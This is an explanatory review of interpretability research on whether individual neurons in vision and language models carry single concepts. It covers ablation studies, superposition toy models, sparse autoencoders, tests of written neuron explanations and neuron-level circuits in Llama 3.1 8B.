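A unit can detect a concept without the network depending on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the more selective units are also the more important ones. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

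They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the damage as the increase in loss on test images. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

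Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalised best were more robust to removing units than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation also made networks more robust, and it made their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels or windows.

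Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. They removed units from AlexNet and from an 18-layer network and measured each class's accuracy separately. Removing an AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

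Both teams' results can be correct because averaging across classes hides these effects. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. In conv5, removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. Removing a more selective unit lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class and less overall.

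Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because each class has only 200 test images and chance alone will produce some large drops. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer at random, removing one random direction at a time and again looking at the worst-affected class. Removing units did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

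They also tested whether a unit's interpretation predicts the effect of removing it. They trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict which class's accuracy would fall most, using only how well each unit matched the labelled concepts. On two other AlexNets, the classifier named the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units, which is far better than chance but still less than half.

### Larger vision models

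Newer work, mostly comparisons between networks, supports the idea that neuron axes are special in vision models. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. If the axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separately trained networks to share them.

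In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for matching neurons in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on the same 50,000 generated images and counted two neurons as a match if each correlated more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the opposite model. Untrained networks had very few matches.

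The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about 5 times as many matched ones, so their share falls by two thirds. To measure interpretability, Dravid and colleagues showed a language model the top 20 images for each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. In larger models, matched neurons passed this test more often and unmatched ones less often. This suggests that as models grow, single-neuron interpretation works better for a shrinking minority of neurons and worse for the rest. However, the test relied on top images, like the 2013 comparison, and did not include random directions.

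Neither study rotates a layer and counts the detectors again. The rotation result still holds, and the agreement between networks makes it more plausible that it extends to modern models, but the 80% figure applies only to AlexNet.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision

Much recent work looks for directions that are easier to interpret than those of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation pattern with a few of them. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the 768 channels of an aircraft classifier. One feature responded to the struts between a biplane's wings. Another responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the area around the engines, so SAE features can be polysemantic too.

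The available measures disagree about whether such features are more interpretable than neurons. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets. In their main test, a language model used captions of image patches to generate a tentative description of what a feature responded to, then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every SAE reconstructed the original activity well. In a small survey, these scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

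*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses another measure, the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly each one activates the feature. It covers a large set of images instead of only the few that activate the feature most, and it works for neurons as well as SAE features. Chiaburu and colleagues found that it did not correlate with the caption test. Their main results also include no scores for the models' original axes. A fair comparison would use the same test for neurons, SAE features and random directions.

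### Rotating a modular-addition layer

For modular addition, one can calculate the effect of a rotation without an experiment. If two neurons have different frequencies but equal amplitudes, rotating their axes by an angle α of up to 45° lowers the share of each axis's strongest frequency to cos²α. By the 85% standard that Nanda and colleagues used, both axes stop counting as single-frequency at about 23°.

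A random rotation of a whole layer has a much stronger effect. In the p = 23 network of He and colleagues, suppose that the 11 frequency groups are equal in size and amplitude, with evenly spread phases. Along a random direction, the energy shares then behave approximately like the pieces of a stick broken at ten random points. The largest share is on average

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27

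and the chance that it exceeds 0.85 is about 11 × 0.15¹⁰, or less than one in ten million. Almost certainly, none of the 512 rotated axes would count as single-frequency.

Rotating only within a frequency group does not have this effect. Mixing waves of the same frequency changes only their amplitude and phase, so all 11 frequencies would still have detectors.

This is exact for the weighted sums before ReLU. After ReLU, some combinations cancel the main wave. For example, two neurons with phases half a turn apart sum to |x|, which has no single-input wave at the main frequency.

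The modular case shows that the AlexNet result is ambiguous. A random rotation mixes all 256 units, so it would destroy detectors whether each concept had its own unit or was shared by a small group of units. To distinguish these possibilities, one could rotate only the units that detect the same concept and see whether the new axes still detect it. Some evidence already suggests that groups matter. When Zhou and colleagues removed the most important conv5 units for a scene class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five units and more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

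## Neurons that carry several features at once

Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. In the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responds strongly to images of lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both examples, from work by Dreyer and colleagues, as typical of the confusing results of interpreting neurons one at a time.

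Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that carry several features, and the main argument against treating the neuron as the unit of analysis. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several of them.

### Two features in one hidden unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to analyse fully. Each network compresses a list x of n features into m hidden units, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs the list:

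h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

In the smallest example, two features share one hidden unit with weights of 1 and −1, so the unit's value h is the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature, and ReLU(−h) recovers the second.

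| First feature | Second feature | Hidden unit | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The reconstruction fails only when both features are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on 0.01% of inputs.

The alternative is to reserve the unit for the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is active with probability q and both are equally important, the expected squared errors are:

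both features in one unit: q²/3
first feature only: q/3 − q²/4

Sharing the unit gives a smaller error whenever q is below 4/7. At q = 0.01, the error is about 99 times smaller. If both features are always active, sharing gives an error four times larger.

The ReLU in the readout makes this sharing possible. Without it, a value of 0.8 for the first feature would also produce −0.8 for the second. Sharing would then give twice the error of dropping a feature, even with the best choice of b and however rare the features were.

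Elhage and colleagues use the term "interference" for the effect of one feature on another's readout. ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active, and a negative bias b can also remove small positive interference. With five features in two dimensions, how the network represented them depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

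Only m directions in an m-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have an overlap of about 1/√512, or 0.04. If five other features are active at equal strength, their combined interference when reading out one feature is typically about √(5/512), or 10% of that feature's strength. With 500 other active features, the interference would be 99%, and the readout would be useless. A large layer can therefore store very many features, provided that few of them are active at once.

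### Adding neurons to the toy model

The hidden layer in this model has no privileged basis, so its units are not neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with ReLU in the hidden layer, using five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features stored |
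|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The same architecture can therefore have only monosemantic neurons or only polysemantic ones, depending on how often the features occur. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a similar pattern when all features are equally important. The feature directions can be perpendicular until the network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions. After that they must overlap, even if the network still leaves some features out.

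Superposition is harder to establish in a real network because measuring it exactly requires knowing the true features, which is possible only in toy models (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025). Language models still provide suggestive evidence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found polysemantic neurons in their early layers that fire on many unrelated word sequences, and used the compound "social security" as a worked example of superposition. The toy model predicts superposition in these layers because possible word sequences far outnumber a layer's dimensions and each one is rare.

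### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose two neurons output (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2, where f and g are features. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features have perpendicular directions, so the next layer can recover each one exactly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The others are nonlinear representations of features and compositional representations that have no separate features.

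Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues argue that random starting weights sometimes make one neuron the best early match for two unrelated features. Training then strengthens both matches, even if other neurons are free.

With n features and m neurons, any two features have the same best-matching neuron with probability 1/m, so such accidents could affect roughly n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs on average. For 256 features, that is about 128 pairs with 256 neurons, and still about eight with 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature. Roughly half of these pairs would have opposite signs, as in the two-feature unit above. If the two features rarely occur together, sharing a neuron adds almost nothing to the loss, so training has little tendency to undo it.

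*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) supports the idea that initialization affects how many neurons become monosemantic. Giving the neurons a negative initial bias produced more monosemantic neurons without raising the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features, so at least some of the polysemantic neurons in those networks were avoidable.

Separately trained networks mix the same features, which accident alone cannot explain. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic features in language models transfer across architectures and training regimes, and concluded that superposition is not random. The training data presumably influences which features share neurons. In the toy model, features tend to point in opposite directions if they never occur together and in perpendicular directions if they always do.

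Lecomte and colleagues do not present their explanation as a replacement for superposition, and a large network could easily contain both kinds of polysemantic neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a list of neuron labels cannot distinguish the two kinds. To show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, researchers have to recover that many features from its activity.

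### Why frequencies might not share neurons

The transformer that adds modulo 113 lacks the conditions that favour superposition. Every frequency is present on every input. The wave cos(w(a + b)) is never exactly zero, because 113 is odd, and sin(w(a + b)) is zero for only one of the 113 possible sums. If two frequencies shared a direction, they would interfere on almost every input. They also don't need to share, because ten output directions fit easily in 512 neurons. This could be why the neurons in modular-addition networks are so much cleaner than those in language models.

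So far this argument rests only on an analogy with the toy model, but parts of it can be checked. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features within a set always occurred together. The network represented the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions, as the argument requires for frequencies that are always present together.

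The networks that Liu and Lu trained on partly wrong labels offer another check of this argument. A memorised wrong label matters for only one of about 6,400 training pairs, so it is an extremely sparse feature. If the argument is right, such labels can share neurons with the waves. In those networks, a neuron often held part of the rule and part of the label noise.

However, ample room does not explain why each neuron has a single frequency, since ten perpendicular directions could run diagonally across the neurons and mix all five frequencies in each one. The margin theorem provides an explanation for squaring neurons, which produce less useful output when they split their weights between frequencies. The 79 neurons without a dominant frequency respond to all five key frequencies even though the layer has plenty of space, so they are a counterexample to any stronger claim.

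The argument also depends on treating frequencies as the features. One could instead count each of the 113 possible values of a as a feature, active on one input in 113. The embedding table represents these 113 sparse features mainly with six frequencies, or about 12 dimensions, so by this description they are heavily superposed. Elhage and colleagues similarly argue that linear representations exist only relative to a choice of features.

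A more direct test would train one network on many tasks, with modular addition a rare one, and check whether each addition neuron still has a single frequency. Llama-3.1-8B is close to this case, since little of the text it processes requires a sum. Its 28 addition neurons have clear periods on arithmetic prompts, but much of a neuron's output can lie outside the subspace that carries the answer. If the argument is right, these neurons should also respond to unrelated things in ordinary text.

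### Looking for the hidden features

If features overlap, one can search for their directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as in the vision studies. It rewrites a layer's activity, x, as a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)
x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, eᵢ and cᵢ determine when it is active, and dᵢ is its direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

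The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each input from as few features as possible. Barez and colleagues note that the method builds on decades of research into sparse coding and dictionary learning.

In the two-feature unit, an SAE with the directions 1 and −1 would undo the superposition when only one feature is active, because it would output ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It would fail when both are active, because a hidden value of 0.3 could come from feature values of 0.8 and 0.5 or from 0.3 and 0.

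In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Few single neurons in language models have passed such a causal test, though SAEs have faults of their own.

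### Rating features against neurons

An SAE would be unnecessary if its features matched individual neurons. To check whether they did, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for only 9% of the feature's variance.

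The figure could arise even if the neurons are meaningful and each feature involves only a small part of the model. A feature that is the sum of 12 independent neurons with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.29 with each of them. The neurons in the transformer that adds modulo 113 are among the best understood in any network, but waves in a + b account for about 10–20% of the variation in their activations. The correlation between one of these neurons and the best-matching wave in a + b would therefore be at most about 0.3 to 0.45.

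Templeton and colleagues therefore assessed interpretability separately, in three ways:

- They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.
- For 100 random neurons and 100 random features, another language model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation and used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. Its predictions were significantly better on average for the features.
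- Claude 3 Opus also rated how well each explanation fitted the text that activated the neuron or feature, from 0 for completely irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The features again scored significantly higher.

All three comparisons favour the features, but they have the same limits. The features came from the residual stream and the neurons from MLPs, so the two groups describe different activity. The comparisons did not include random directions. A feature could also get a perfect specificity rating while missing most examples of its concept, because the rating covers only text on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to its concept.

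In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced ratings with two mathematical criteria, which were how much of the layer's activity the units reconstruct and what share of the units are stable, meaning roughly that they remain distinguishable from one another when several combine. Neurons necessarily reconstructed all of the activity, but only 0.5% of them counted as stable. Of the SAE features, 68.2% were stable, but their reconstruction explained only 48.8% of the variance.

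### The interpretability illusion

A neuron that looks monosemantic may still respond to several features. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual units in BERT, an early language model. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. On novels, they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have wrongly concluded that the unit responded to a single feature.

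To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
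| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four datasets, units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the model's activity. Similar sentences lie close together, which makes the top examples along almost any direction look alike, as in the 2013 comparison of image neurons with random directions. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top sentences change between datasets.

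However, the near tie between units and random directions is weak evidence about MLP neurons, because the units in this study are coordinates of BERT's final-layer output, which has no privileged basis. The warning about using a single dataset still applies to MLP neurons, since it concerns how researchers select examples.

### Testing written explanations

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real activations. Only 0.6% of the neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

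The researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on text that fits the description and on nothing else. Precision is the share of fitting examples on which the neuron fired, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that were on fitting examples. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when explanations were paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information but are wrong too often to rely on. For example, one neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday.

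Among these top explanations, the original score did not predict accuracy (its correlation with F1 was −0.1). The score used only ten text samples, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong for half of the cases it covers. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random samples exposes the mistake is only about 0.5%.

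Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the output as their explanations predict. As an example, they describe running the model on "The year after 2000 is", recording a neuron's activation, and inserting it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals, and they replaced the activations of groups of neurons of various sizes.

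On most tasks, neurons selected by their written explanations had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Neurons selected because their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. Identifiable groups of neurons therefore carried the concepts. Replacing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour as predicted on any task.

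### What newer evaluations find

Later methods test explanations on examples written for the purpose. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses 40 sentences that should activate a neuron and 40 unrelated ones. This can expose an explanation that is too broad, but is less likely to detect a missing second meaning. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars would pass as a lipstick neuron unless one of the unrelated sentences mentioned a boar. *NeuronScope* (2026), designed for polysemantic neurons, still scores explanations by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This score can miss rare errors unless the test text contains enough of the relevant cases.

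A neuron may also have no well-defined function to explain. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises methods that examine only highly activating samples for ignoring this possibility. It instead proposes treating an explanation as a hypothesis, constructing inputs that should activate the neuron, and checking whether they do.

Evaluations can also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to words with several senses, such as "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. For neurons that the scores flagged, about 57% of the activating input pairs shared a word form and did not involve different concepts. A neuron that detects a particular word is simple to describe, even if the word has two meanings. The text was chosen for its ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary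 text may be lower. The same problem affects SAEs, in which 18–36% of active features did not distinguish between senses.

A neuron that is highly active for two classes may still carry only one feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2 neurons with the highest activations for each class of film review and found that more than 60% of them were the same for both classes. Two random selections of that size would share about 30%. But positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, so many of the shared neurons may respond to a single feature that occurs in both. The paper instead proposes that one neuron can represent different concepts in different ranges of activation, which would make it polysemantic but still interpretable.

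Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary. They define a concept as a set of examples, so the set of inputs that activates a neuron is always a concept, even if no language has a word for it. They cite Cammarata's argument that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. Single-frequency neurons are a clear example of this. But the definition is too broad to settle whether a particular neuron is interpretable. It would count the lipstick and boar neuron as detecting one concept without explaining what the images share.

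Zhang and colleagues also tested whether several unselective units can jointly pick out a human concept. Their units were features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of an image model, and they counted a group as active only when all its members were. For images of tench, a freshwater fish, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.45, while a group of five reached 0.77.

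## Tracing a language model's computation through its neurons

Most researchers who trace how a language model arrives at an answer use SAE features, because they expect individual neurons to be too polysemantic. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a few hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can account for a simple grammatical choice about as compactly as SAE features do. This is strong evidence for working with neurons in a real language model, though it concerns how many neurons take part in a computation, not how many meanings each neuron has.

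### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues tested circuits on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has". Let m be the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A candidate circuit is a set of nodes, each of which is a neuron at one position in the sentence. To remove a node, the researchers fixed its activation at its average over a dataset.

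If the circuit does the work, m should survive when everything else is gone and collapse when only the circuit is gone. Two scores measure this:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no nodes) / (m in the full model − m with no nodes)
completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no nodes) / (m in the full model − m with no nodes)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 4.5 in the full model and 0.5 with no nodes. If the circuit alone gives 4.1, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.9, the completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. If both scores were high, the circuit would be sufficient for the choice, but it would leave out a second way the model can make it.

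Only MLP neurons count as nodes here, and the attention heads remain active throughout, so even a perfect score would leave part of the computation unexplained.

### Before and after the down-projection

Neurons looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, partly because of where researchers measured them. Those studies treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as neurons. The MLP produces this output by applying the down-projection matrix W₂ to its activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, and circuits of the same quality became about 100 times smaller.

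They attribute the difference to the privileged basis, which the activations have and the output coordinates lack. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's 14,336 neurons write to 4,096 coordinates, and a single active neuron changes nearly all of them. If its output weights are roughly normally distributed, the largest 1,800 or so coordinates hold about 90% of the squared length of its output.

This comparison resembles Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet's units, and the neuron axes again do better. But the down-projection also reduces 14,336 numbers to 4,096, and the important output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the important neurons were spread across the model's layers. Rotating the activations themselves would be a cleaner test.

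### Choosing the neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at every position in the text, too many to ablate one at a time. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's contribution from a gradient, which measures how fast m changes when the neuron's activation v changes slightly:

score = v × ∂m/∂v

If there is a matching sentence with the opposite answer, the first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences.

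The estimate would be exact in a linear network, but in a real one the gradient changes as the activations change. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several steps, which took ten backward passes in these experiments. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input. For example, SiLU(x) equals x times the sigmoid of x. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so RelP treats the function as multiplication by 0.88. It also holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the current input.

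Llama's gated neurons still multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6. Without this correction, a path's score would double at each gated layer.

RelP only selects the neurons, and the circuits are tested on the original model. With neurons selected by RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence templates. This closed the gap between neurons and SAE features, even though the SAE circuits had the advantage that they could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node. In two Gemma 2 models, with neurons chosen by integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were again far smaller than those built from output coordinates and came close to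 the SAE circuits.

The circuits look less compact when they include connections as well as neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. The task is also easy, with fixed templates and only two candidate verbs.

Some of the neurons have recognisable grammatical roles. In a larger circuit of 500 nodes, the important neurons at the subject noun were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was singular or plural. One of these, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in the final layers and related to whether the verb was singular or plural.

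### From Dallas to Austin

A harder case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had already found both steps in a Claude model using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries related to SAEs. Arora and colleagues looked for the same two steps in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

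They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers, which left 257. From these they picked 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups: "capital" (6 neurons), "state" (6), "Dallas" (2), "Texas" (2), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). The groups match the categories from the Claude study.

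To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the group's name. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group and, according to its description, responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same form. On more than half of them, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. Huang and colleagues had found no task on which replacing a single neuron changed a model's behaviour as predicted, so this is one of the clearest successes for a single neuron in a language model. The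 change is also more specific than a drop in accuracy, because the model stops after the first of the two steps.

The evidence for the six groups is weaker. Someone who already has categories in mind is likely to find them when picking 23 neurons out of 257 for their meaningful descriptions. The steering results show that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but the other 234 also passed the threshold and have no stated role. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their group's name poorly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words that end in "un".

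Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits because they were active on every dataset and at many positions, and seemed to carry no task-specific information. They resemble the always-active neurons in the transformer that adds modulo 113, which also had no clear interpretation. Leaving them out makes a circuit easier to read, but a full account of the computation would have to include them.

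### How neurons get their descriptions

The hand selection relied on descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated automatically in 2024. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions. A second model, trained for the purpose, used each candidate to predict the neuron's activations, and the candidate that gave the most accurate predictions became the description. Llama's gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, so each neuron has two descriptions, one for each sign.

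These descriptions can miss what a neuron does in a particular task. In a set of addition problems, one layer-21 neuron's score picked out sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description mentions the conjunction "and". Another neuron picked out sums ending in 7. Its description does include that digit, but as part of years such as 2017 in text about American presidents.

Part of the problem is that descriptions usually come from the text immediately around the word on which a neuron fires. A follow-up paper, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured how far back the relevant text lies. It traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to earlier words. The preceding eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also be distant. In more than half of cases, the layer-0 neuron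 that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position.

ADAG describes a neuron by which words in the prompt drive it and which answers it makes more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then write and score labels for each group. On the capitals task, Arora and colleagues tested how well these labels and human ones predicted the groups' behaviour. For the words that drive a group, the average correlation was 0.77 with automatic labels and 0.78 with human ones. For the effects on the answers, it was 0.81 with automatic labels and 0.65 with human ones. Part of the automatic labels' advantage on effects may arise because the system keeps the best-scoring of several candidate labels.

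A reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to read, which is the main practical limitation of the first paper. Grouping the neurons deals with this, but the researcher still has to choose the number of groups, and the labels now describe groups rather than individual neurons.

### A small circuit can contain neurons with several meanings

A small circuit is weak evidence of how many meanings a neuron has. Suppose a task involves only the first feature of the toy unit that stores two features with weights of 1 and −1. The unit alone then forms a perfect circuit, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and the test can't reveal the second feature because that feature never occurs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found neurons that respond to many unrelated word sequences, and any of these neurons could be part of a small circuit for one of those sequences. *Individual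 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar point about single weights, which can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Arora and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with superposition. Researchers have to examine a neuron across all kinds of text to find out whether it has one meaning.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, reported an attempt to trace a language model's computation through its neurons. In an essay quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributed most apparent polysemanticity to neurons that generalise in steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and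 then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A pole appears to mean one sign of a neuron's activation, so the estimate is less decisive than it sounds. The toy unit with two features has two perfectly clean poles, even though it is the simplest example of superposition. Some neurons in Llama's agreement circuit have a similar split. One in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Counting each pole separately would make both poles of such a neuron look monosemantic.

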